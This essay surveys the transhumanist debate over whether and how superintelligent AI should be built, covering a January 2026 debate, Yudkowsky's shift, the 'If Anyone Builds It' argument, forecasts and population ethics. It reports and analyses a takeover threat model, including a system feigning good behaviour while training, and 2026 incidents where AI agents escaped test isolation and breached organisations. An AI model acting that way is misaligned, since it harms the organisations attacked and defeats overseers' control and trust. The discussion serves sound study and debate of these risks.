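# Should AI development proceed, and on what moral terms? The debate among transhumanists and moral futurists

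## The dispute and the people in it

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the present limits of body and mind. It took its modern shape in the late 1980s and the 1990s, largely on internet mailing lists. Many people on those lists looked to artificial intelligence to achieve these aims, because a machine far cleverer than its makers might find cures that they could not. Transhumanists no longer agree that anyone should build such a machine. On 9 January 2026, four of them who had known each other since the 1990s argued about it for about an hour at an online event held by Humanity+, the movement's main association. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the world to stop trying to build one. Max More thought that stopping might be the greater danger. Anders Sandberg hoped that enough imperfect safeguards would do, and Natasha Vita-More wanted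 people to change along with the machines.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every domain. Many people expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI because of an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965 and Bostrom (2005) retells in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed everyone at such tasks could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Transhumanists have never all believed in it, and Bostrom noted in 2005 that some of them expected no sudden change from AI.

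Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims and respect the limits its makers intend. Some writers use the word more loosely, to mean that people and machines share core values. The difference matters because a system could obey its makers perfectly even if they wanted something terrible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The second part of that definition covers futures in which people survive but never recover, for instance under a permanent tyranny. Because the definition includes such futures, each side can accuse the other of running an existential risk.

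### The debate of January 2026

Vita-More's Human+ AI Project staged the event without a moderator. The fullest written account of the recording, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), is an unsigned summary with quotations. Its names need checking, because it attributes the opening remarks on machine consciousness to the entrepreneur Peter Voss and omits the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) names as a speaker on that subject. The Mindplex reporter places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", so his judgments of who argued well are partisan.

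Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, objects to a method of building AI rather than to any one product. Today's best-known systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text. Their inner workings come from training rather than from code written line by line, and engineers can only partly interpret them. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence made by any such "black box" method, LLM or not, would kill everyone. Given how the industry has behaved, he now doubts even a transparent "white box" design. He wants a treaty against building superintelligence, which the United States and China would enforce by bombing a defector's data centres if necessary.

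More, the philosopher who wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism, does not claim that the risk is zero, but he argues that a ban would also lead to deaths. Everyone alive is dying of ageing, he says, and AGI might help to end that. He also thinks that only a "global authoritarian regime" could enforce a ban. His argument rests on his proactionary principle, that regulators should weigh the harms of restricting a technology as seriously as the harms of allowing it.

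Sandberg, a neuroscientist who has worked at Oxford on long-term risks, takes the danger seriously but thinks proof of safety is the wrong thing to ask for. He prefers the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which every layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. He conceded to Yudkowsky that the layers fail in the end, and said that the practical question was how many people could build. Some threats, such as nuclear weapons, need control from the top, while scattered defenders can contain others, such as computer viruses. He suggested that AI may lie somewhere between the two.

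Vita-More, a designer and former president of the Extropy Institute, dislikes the choice between prohibition and headlong speed. In her invitation to the event, she instead offered "cognitive co-evolution", meaning that people discern, adopt and adapt as machine intelligence grows (Vita-More, 2025, *AI and Human Change*). Stellar Moments also credits her with "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the preferences that machines express; Mindplex reports the same idea without naming the speaker. The written case against Yudkowsky, on her project's page, is that his metaphors leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems and "collapse possibility into inevitability". This is a fair complaint about the certainty of his slogan, but it assumes a good deal as an answer to his argument, because he disputes whether human oversight still works on a system cleverer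 than its overseers.

The four came closest to a direct clash over the paperclip maximiser, an old thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips and takes people apart for their atoms, without any malice towards them. More asked why many AIs, with different starting points, training and pressures, should all end up behaving in the same anti-human way. He expected them to make trade-offs and settle for good enough. Yudkowsky replied that "something with a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you", will look to you much like something with one. This partly answers More's question. The AIs would not all have to be hostile, since indifference would be enough to cause the harm and there are a great many ways to be indifferent. But the argument depends on the words "none of which is friendly to you", and Yudkowsky's reply includes no reason to think that training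 would leave friendliness out entirely.

Sandberg then suggested that AI might turn out as humans did under evolution. Natural selection "optimises" only for the spread of genes, but human beings escaped its control and became far richer than anything it favoured. If AI is to its makers as humans are to natural selection, however, the makers lose control, and whether the result is good depends on whether it matters that their successors are not human. Yudkowsky called nature "wonderful but also pretty horrifying" and declined to bet on AI turning out as well.

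He has "some hope" for making people cleverer, and he was receptive to Sandberg's favourite alternative, whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail that it runs. He argued that many humans start out friendly and that it is possible to tell whether an attempt to make them smarter has worked, whereas getting a young AI to say the right things today is no guide to what it will do once it is much smarter than people. He wants to forbid superintelligent AI but still wants greater-than-human minds, so his quarrel with More is within transhumanism.

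Yudkowsky summed up the hour by saying "we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That seems about half right. All four want humanity to survive, and if More came to share Yudkowsky's forecast, he would presumably stop objecting to a halt. But suppose they agreed that superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and a nine-in-ten chance of curing ageing. Someone who counts only people now alive might take those odds, since all of them will die anyway without the cure, while someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent would want far better odds. A forecast can't settle whom to count, and More relies on the first way of counting when he appeals to people now dying, but doesn't defend it.

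### How one movement came to hold both views

More and the writer Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 ("extropy" is a playful opposite of entropy). Their creed included "dynamic optimism" and, at first, a libertarian faith in "spontaneous order", which More later replaced with the milder "open society". According to Bostrom, the institute's mailing list probably mattered more than its conferences, and many people first encountered transhumanist ideas through the list in the mid-nineties. Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson were among its more thoughtful regulars.

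Superintelligence was a standing topic. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) comes from a two-week discussion of this "singularity" in September 1998, in which Vinge and a young Yudkowsky both took part. One thread was about whether humans could understand their successors at all. A little later, people who wanted to discuss the more extreme possibilities seriously, chiefly Yudkowsky, gathered on a smaller list called SL4.

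The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, partly to win academic respect and partly to shake off the "cultishness" that some critics saw in the earlier gatherings. The association needed a statement of principles, and successive versions show how the movement's attitude to risk changed. Bostrom (1998) circulated a draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, on the Extropians list on 27 March. One point was that people have a better chance of turning technology to their advantage by embracing it than by trying "to ban or prohibit it". Another was that it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia" blocked the benefits, and also if intelligent life went extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technology.

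Twelve days later, in *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) announced a version that "will have to do for now". In the same message he changed his one-sentence definition of transhumanism. He used to say that we "can and should" use technology to overcome our biological limits. In the new sentence he predicted that technology would dramatically transform the human condition, and he approved of using "rational methods" to overcome those limits. Under this definition, a transhumanist could accept the prediction and conclude that the rational method, in the case of AI, is to stop.

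A 2002 version of the Transhumanist Declaration, which survives in French as the *Déclaration transhumaniste*, already included minds with artificial brains among those whose well-being transhumanists should promote. The board of Humanity+ adopted the present text in March 2009. The organization had just changed its name from the World Transhumanist Association, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity Plus and the Transhumanist Declaration*. The Mormon group calls the Declaration "the nearest thing transhumanism has to a shared creed". Humanity+ credits the original, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), to twenty-two people, including More, Vita-More and Bostrom but not Yudkowsky.

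Four of its eight points bear directly on the dispute over AI, two of them on risk:

- On risk, the signatories accept that new technology could plausibly cost humanity "most, or even all, of what we hold valuable", and they want the reduction of existential risks "heavily funded".
- On policy, they ask for a "responsible and inclusive moral vision" that takes opportunities and risks seriously, respects individual rights and remembers future generations.
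- On artificial minds, they advocate the well-being of "all sentience", including "any future artificial intellects".

The 2009 text replaces the March 1998 draft's sentence against bans with a promise to "carefully deliberate how best to reduce risks and expedite beneficial applications". More and Yudkowsky could both sign that, which limits what anyone can prove by quoting it. Another limit is that the signatories worried "especially" about bad or careless people misusing powerful technology, while Yudkowsky fears a tool that acts on aims of its own without anyone misusing it.

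Bostrom had meanwhile named the larger worry "existential risk". In 2002 he defined this as a risk where a bad outcome would destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and he ranked superintelligence and nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) high among such risks. Unlike the usual wording, his covers machines that outlived us, since they would also be intelligent life originating on Earth. Read literally, the 2002 definition might not count our extinction as a catastrophe if those machines flourished afterward. Whether it should count is a large part of the dispute over succession, the replacement of humans by AI as the beings who shape the future.

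Early on, people could worry about AI without wanting to stop it. When Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, proposed in 2000 that humanity give up AI, nanotechnology and genetics, several people replied that a ban was unrealistic, would sacrifice great benefits, and might raise the danger by driving the work underground or to less scrupulous countries. People still make all these arguments. But Bostrom, writing as a transhumanist in 2005, allowed that if people could one day build something able to destroy the human race, such as a superintelligent machine, it could be a "crime against humanity" to go ahead "without a thorough risk analysis and the installation of adequate safety features". The founders' position was therefore already conditional, but they had not settled who would decide whether the conditions were met.

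### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky's position changed more than anyone else's. When he was about twenty, he wrote *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a programme for reaching superintelligence as fast as possible. Programmers around the world would build a "seed AI" that was less intelligent than a person at first but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. The target was 2010, "with 2005 being preferable". He defined failure as an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, and wrote that billions of deaths "would probably count as at least a partial failure". He told supporters to prepare for government interference, to oppose regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed. He considered Australia, or if necessary China, as a refuge for the work.

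Yudkowsky explained the hurry in *Raised in Technophilia*, an essay of September 2008 reprinted on the website Read the Sequences. He described growing up certain that people who warned about technology were on the wrong side of history. He thought the record gave him some grounds for this, and cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000. He first began to doubt his view in 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts assured him that defence against hostile nanotechnology would be easy. He pointed out that attack had beaten defence since the atomic bomb, and noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He still decided to go "full steam ahead on AI", but his new reason was to have it before nanotechnology arrived.

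He had not yet doubted that a superintelligence would be good. He had treated any movement towards it as pure gain, and so had no reason to ask what goals it would have. He took up that question around 2000, the year he helped to found the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky (2001) tried to answer it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* with a design for a benevolent machine. The institute still meant to start programming as soon as it had the money. Some years later he concluded that he did not know how to do it safely, and he eventually wrote on his website that everything he had written in 2002 or earlier was "completely obsolete". In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in the January debate he treated Friendly AI itself as a project that the industry's turn to black boxes had overtaken.

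His premises changed less than his conclusion. In 1999, as in 2026, he thought that superintelligence was possible and that it would decide the future, for good or ill, quite possibly within his lifetime. Those beliefs make speed look like a duty to someone who also thinks that great intelligence brings good aims, and make a halt look right to someone who doesn't. More never made the switch because he never held the premises as strongly. He expects many AIs, trade-offs and time to correct mistakes, and in such a world neither the 1999 plan nor the 2026 treaty makes much sense.

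*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gathers evidence that Yudkowsky has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. The 1999 timetable fits that description. This record is a reason to discount his certainty and to examine his argument instead of taking his word, but it has no bearing on the argument itself. The critic later said that a second version of the post should either drop its overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly. One could equally credit Yudkowsky for publicly giving up a position on which he had staked his life's work. Others who started out close to him went the opposite way. By 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was attacking the "scary idea" of Yudkowsky's institute in an essay, and his reading list in Shapira, *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, includes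 both that essay and his reply to the 2025 book.

### The options in dispute

People outside the movement have since joined the argument. "Moral futurist" is a working label here for someone who judges paths of technological development by the moral quality of the future they lead to, and wants development governed accordingly. It does not name an organised school, and both transhumanists and their critics can be moral futurists. The label is unrelated to "moral futurism" as Karl Popper used the term, for the error of holding that whatever is going to prevail is therefore right.

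Accelerationists hold that AI should advance as fast as possible, with little or no deliberate restraint. The best-known example is the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up protective technologies in particular, an approach he calls "d/acc" and has debated with Shapira. In a recent paper on timing, Bostrom has moved towards favouring haste, at least from the standpoint of someone who counts only people now alive. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked in 2023 for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. In December 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* (2025) carried a debate between the institute's Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball. By then the institute was calling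 for a moratorium with conditions but no date.

The four debaters do not fit these positions neatly. Yudkowsky comes closest to prohibition until conditions are met, and his condition is something like cleverer humans having solved alignment. Sandberg's layers of defence resemble Buterin's programme. Max More opposes bans but asks for informed risk-taking, which is less than Andreessen wants. Vita-More would probably reject this list of positions.

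| Option | What it asks for | A holder |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Build as fast as possible, with little or no deliberate restraint | Marc Andreessen |
| Fast development with a late pause | Move quickly to AGI, then stop briefly for safety work before full deployment | Nick Bostrom, for many of the cases he models |
| Defensive acceleration | Speed up the technologies that protect people ahead of those that threaten them | Vitalik Buterin |
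| Slowing to a set date | Hold back for a period fixed in advance | The Future of Life Institute in 2023 (at least six months) |
| Prohibition until conditions are met | No superintelligence before broad scientific consensus and public buy-in | The Future of Life Institute in 2025 |
| Permanent renunciation | Give up the dangerous line of research, with no date for taking it up again | Bill Joy |

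## Checking what is assumed about superintelligence

Each of those options depends on a forecast. People who want to build quickly usually assume that superintelligence is possible, that it could arrive in time for people who are now old or ill, and that it would help them greatly. People who want to stop often share the first two assumptions but add that it would probably kill everyone. Evidence can support or undermine these claims, but it can't settle the moral question of whose interests count.

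### Whether anyone can build it, and when

The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible. It is unlikely to be the best possible design, since evolution had to fit it inside a skull and supply it with energy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and so has a stake in the answer, avoids the word "superintelligence" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and describes "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. He envisions millions of copies running at ten to a hundred times human speed. Even if no single copy thought better than the best living scientist, together they might outperform any human institution.

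In *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter in the book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, the philosopher Tanya De Villiers-Botha (2025) doubts that there is one thing called superintelligence to build. She points out that bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are clever in different ways, each suited to its own life. An AI could therefore improve at language without improving at science or at dealing with people. She allows that human-level AI is possible in principle but sees no grounds for confidence about anything beyond it. This variety of intelligence is a good reason to distrust a single scale, but a weaker reason to doubt that superintelligence is feasible, because a machine could pass people on one dimension after another. Her evidence about the failings of AI systems comes mostly from 2024 and earlier, and the systems have improved a lot since.

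Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though he said it might take much longer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Part of the gap comes from the institute's definition, which requires AGI to beat nine in ten professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. Part also comes from real disagreement among informed people, which is a reason to distrust any date given without a wide margin.

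AGI would also have to lead to something much stronger. Good's intelligence explosion is the usual reason for expecting this to happen fast. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but in a footnote he predicts a smaller effect than many people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If he is right, people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes, as More expects but Yudkowsky does not.

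### What it could do for people

Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days. He borrows from economics the idea that an air force short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. A shortage of other things can limit the benefit of intelligence in the same way, so he asks how much greater intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon.

He lists five things that limit what intelligence can do. Experiments take time because researchers have to wait for cells and animals to grow and respond. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are more theories than accelerators can test. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Human institutions change slowly, and a well-behaved AI would not break the law to hurry them. Physical laws can't be changed. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits eventually, for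 instance through laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

Amodei's optimism about biology depends on his estimate that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and many of the discoveries came years later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and directs people or robots to carry them out. This leads to his best-known forecast, 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years,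 which the website AI for Less Suffering lists among the essay's claims.

Discoveries must still be tested before they become treatments, and Amodei concedes that experiments on people often take years, or decades where researchers need to know the long-term outcome. He attributes some of the delay in clinical trials to bureaucracy and much of the rest to drugs that barely work, whose small effects are hard to detect. That explanation is plausible for a cancer drug that shrinks tumours within weeks, but it helps less with ageing, because the direct way to find out whether a treatment lets people live to 120 is to wait. Amodei thinks that lifespans could double to about 150, and suggests that the most important need may be reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurements that would show early whether ageing had slowed. But researchers would have to follow people for a long time to be sure that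 a biomarker predicted longer life.

Someone who is eighty when AGI arrives might not live to benefit from it. This weakens the transhumanist case but doesn't defeat it, because a first treatment that added ten years would keep some people alive long enough to receive a second, and More claims only that AGI *might* help to end ageing.

Amodei is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease. His best case is growth of 20 per cent a year in poor countries, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. De Villiers-Botha's main objection applies here. She argues that problems such as poverty and climate change persist partly because solving them would require large numbers of people, who habitually follow their short-term interests, to act differently. There may be no solution that would work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to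 everyone. An AI that could get every government to cooperate would also be more alarming than one that could solve problems in chemistry.

She adds a dilemma. A maximally intelligent machine might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations could take too long to be useful. A more limited machine is more likely, but may lack the abilities the problem requires. Amodei's millions of scientists are an example of the second kind, and she leaves open the empirical question of whether they would lack anything essential. Her conclusion is narrower than her title. She opposes the proposal, made by some in the industry, to make climate change worse now in the hope that superintelligence will repair it later. She seems right about that, but her argument barely applies to medicine, because treating a tumour does not require coordinating the world's governments.

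*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) raises a more radical doubt, whether general intelligence is good for a species at all. It proposes judging intelligence by how long lineages last. Horseshoe crabs have persisted for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. Small bodies and broad diets helped animals survive the great extinctions, but Klotz finds no sign that intelligence did. Meanwhile, people have invented several ways to wipe themselves out, most of them in the last century. Klotz thinks even a perfectly aligned AI could inherit this problem, because the power to change the world exceeds the ability to foresee the results.

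The comparison with horseshoe crabs is lopsided because it sets a whole lineage against a single species. Humans belong to the primates, which go back tens of millions of years. Klotz himself acknowledges survivorship bias, since extinct lineages drop out of the comparison, and he calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. He also measures how long lineages last, which is rarely why people want AGI. They want it to cure diseases, and wiping out smallpox was worth doing whether or not brains help a lineage last for half a billion years.

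His point about foresight is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the horseshoe crabs. Knowledge that helps someone design a vaccine may also help someone design a pathogen. Anyone who counts the cures that AI might bring should also count these dangers, even if the AI does exactly what its owner asks.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out a condition. In the sentence that Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, quotes from the book, Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the thesis as a claim about the default outcome, which is that people lose control. The argument has roughly six steps:

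1. Machines can become much better than people at predicting the world and steering it, which is what the book means by intelligence.
2. Developers train these machines instead of designing them, and nobody can yet read off from the result what the system will pursue.
3. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks gives it persistent goals, but not necessarily the intended ones. Natural selection made people like sweet food because it was rich in energy, and people then invented sweeteners that contain almost none.
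4. Very few goals are best served by keeping humans alive and well. Humans take up resources and might build a rival machine, so a system with almost any other goal would have a reason to get rid of them.
5. A superintelligence would win the conflict, probably by means that nobody had thought of.
6. There is no second try. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and then have to rely on those methods with the first system that is strong enough.

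None of these steps is silly, but the conclusion is too confident. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 53 per cent chance. That would be terrifying and more than enough to justify drastic action, but it is far from the certainty implied by "everyone dies".

The third and fourth steps seem the most doubtful. Developers can, to some extent, look ahead, inspect their systems and retrain them, which natural selection couldn't do. They also don't need to instil perfect values for humanity to survive. A small amount of concern for people might be enough if keeping them alive took very little of a superintelligence's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system clever enough to understand its training would behave well for as long as this served its real goals, so developers couldn't tell whether the concern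 was there. This is a serious reason for doubt about any particular system, but it doesn't show that the concern would be absent.

Another objection is that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant and so could not go badly wrong. De Villiers-Botha sees some merit in this, but understanding what people want is different from caring about it. Fraudsters, for example, can understand their victims without caring about them. She doesn't dismiss the danger either. She argues that a machine able to solve problems people can't would need the freedom to set its own goals, some of which might be bad for humans. Her doubts about the benefits are therefore little reason to worry less about the risk.

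Reviewers have mostly criticized the book's premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the case a "daisy chain of thought experiments" and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their conclusion in the definition of intelligence. This accusation has some merit. If intelligence just means skill at steering the world, then a superintelligence wins any conflict almost by definition, and the real question is whether developers will build anything that meets the definition. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises and finds it less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing. Kraus (2025) objects in the title of *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the matter is still open.

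AI researchers as a group are less certain than either side. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5 per cent. A different group of respondents was asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the figures depend partly on the wording and on who answered. Only about one in seven of the researchers invited took part. The survey, now three years old, is decent evidence that many experts don't dismiss the danger, but poor evidence for any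 exact number.

### What the systems of 2026 show

Amodei's later essay on risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same definition of powerful AI for the level at which AI raises concerns for civilisation. The same abilities would bring both the cures and the danger, so it makes sense to ask how many of these abilities already exist.

One relevant ability is working alone on long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Another ability is mathematics. The news site QbitAI reported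 in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult problems. The best score in July 2025, on an earlier version of the problem set, was about 5 per cent.

Progress this fast makes it hard to insist that powerful AI is far off. But the tests mostly use tasks with checkable answers, and the METR figure is based on a 50% success rate. High scores on such tests don't show that a system could run a laboratory, let alone persuade a parliament.

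AI's contributions to biology so far are real but modest. Amodei cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a Copenhagen group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Neither case is a treatment for ageing, and it isn't clear how much Claude contributed to the enzyme discovery.

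That year, there were also cases where AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, went beyond what anyone had authorised. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a supposedly isolated test of hacking ability. METR investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had configured wrongly. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

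These incidents lend some support to the third step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since the agents pursued a goal in ways that their makers didn't want. They also count against relying on isolation to contain dangerous systems. But people discovered what had happened and intervened, and the incidents don't show that the agents were indifferent to human life or that a stronger system could have defeated everyone who tried to stop it.

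Yudkowsky and Soares hold that good behaviour in weak systems proves little about strong ones. Bad behaviour in weak systems is somewhat stronger evidence, because a safety method that already fails on a weak system gives nobody a reason to trust it on a strong one.

### How much of the dispute is factual

Yudkowsky said in the January debate that the four speakers disagreed about predictions, not values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested a similar claim on a much larger group in *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show, said about AI in its first 493 episodes, up to March 2026.

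Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. This produced 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances (some guests appeared more than once). Most conclusions rested on a single chain of reasoning, typically with four to seven premises.

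On existential risk there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The models compared them in pairs, leaving out pairs from the same person, and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then identified the root disagreements, those that did not follow from others. On average, about 40 per cent of these concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current facts and 11 per cent values.

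The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects machines to improve gradually and good AI systems to keep bad ones in check. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of AI is impossible, answers that extinction leaves no second chance. They agree about the present state of the technology, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

There are reasons for caution. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left more than 40 per cent of their value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and had no reservations about 196, but they checked only the extraction, not the later comparison of pairs. But the method can find disputes about values. Values and definitions played a larger part in disagreements about AI companions, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. An earlier project that brought opposing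 experts together for months also concluded that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

The finding partly supports Yudkowsky. The podcast guests were mostly arguing about how dangerous AI is, which is a factual question, so it's not surprising that their reasons were mostly factual. But people who share a forecast can still disagree about whether to build AI. LeCun and Yampolskiy can both call extinction unacceptable and still disagree about how large a chance of it anyone may take, or for whose benefit.

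## Deciding whose interests count

In the earlier case, superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and otherwise ends ageing. If fifty years of safety work would cut the danger to one in a hundred, people who accepted all these numbers would still disagree about whether to wait. Someone who counts only people now alive will think the delay terrible, because most of today's adults would die in the meantime, while someone who counts everyone who might ever live will think fifty years is almost nothing. A person who also counts animals, or machines that may be able to feel, will want to know what happens to them afterwards. A person who cares most about preventing extreme suffering may think some outcomes would be worse than everyone dying.

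### People now alive and people who may never exist

The person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the value of lives whose existence depends on our choice. The two views disagree, for example, about an island whose 100 inhabitants can take a drug that gives each of them ten more good years but leaves them sterile. Without the drug, they will have 1,000 descendants over the coming centuries, each with 80 good years. The person-affecting view implies that the islanders should take it, unless they badly want children, because they gain 1,000 good years between them and the descendants lose nothing by never existing. The impersonal view weighs against taking it, because the drug would add 1,000 good years but prevent 80,000.

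On the person-affecting view, as worded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. Most people find this idea natural, but it protects very few future people. Who comes into existence depends on which sperm meets which egg, so a policy big enough to change the course of a century also changes who is alive at the end of it.

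Suppose a government rushes its AI programme, and people two hundred years later have cramped, unfree lives that are still just worth living. If the government had taken more care, different people would have lived much better lives. The rush made nobody worse off, since its apparent victims would otherwise not exist, but most people still think the government did something wrong. This is the nonidentity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit did much to make famous. He called the correct theory of such cases "Theory X", and the problem seems to show that this theory, in his words, "will not take a person-affecting form".

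The best-known impersonal theory is total utilitarianism, on which people should make total well-being as large as possible. It too has an embarrassing result, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with splendid lives, worth 100 units of well-being each, add up to a trillion units. Ten trillion people with lives barely worth living, at one unit each, add up to ten trillion, so their world counts as better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Repugnant Conclusion*, philosophers have found this result surprisingly hard to avoid without accepting something equally counterintuitive.

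The survey *Population Ethics* lists several attempts. One is to judge a population by its average well-being, but then adding people in torment to a world of people in worse torment counts as an improvement. Another is to count only well-being above some critical level. Compromise views give extra weight to people who would exist either way, but *The Person Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* argues that such views are either counterintuitive themselves or compatible with utilitarianism.

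Neither objection refutes the view it targets, but the nonidentity problem bears more directly on AI, because a rushed launch that leaves later generations with a worse world is the sort of case it describes. The other objection involves a choice between ten billion splendid lives and ten trillion dull ones, which nobody deciding about AI has to make.

### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how much is lost, on the impersonal view, by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. Machinery built around a single star might carry out 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run about 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential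 lives. Bostrom gives this as about 10²⁹ lives a second (the division comes out nearer 3 × 10²⁸, but the difference doesn't affect the argument). For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he repeated the estimate with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that this argument favors safety over speed, even though it looks like an overwhelming case for speed. An existential catastrophe would eliminate the good future that a delay would only postpone. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

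The comparison is sound. If the good future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it, the same expected loss as an extra 1 per cent chance of losing it all. If it would last several billion years, the acceptable delay is longer. In the opening example, where fifty years of work cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, even waiting about 90 million years would be worthwhile by the same arithmetic.

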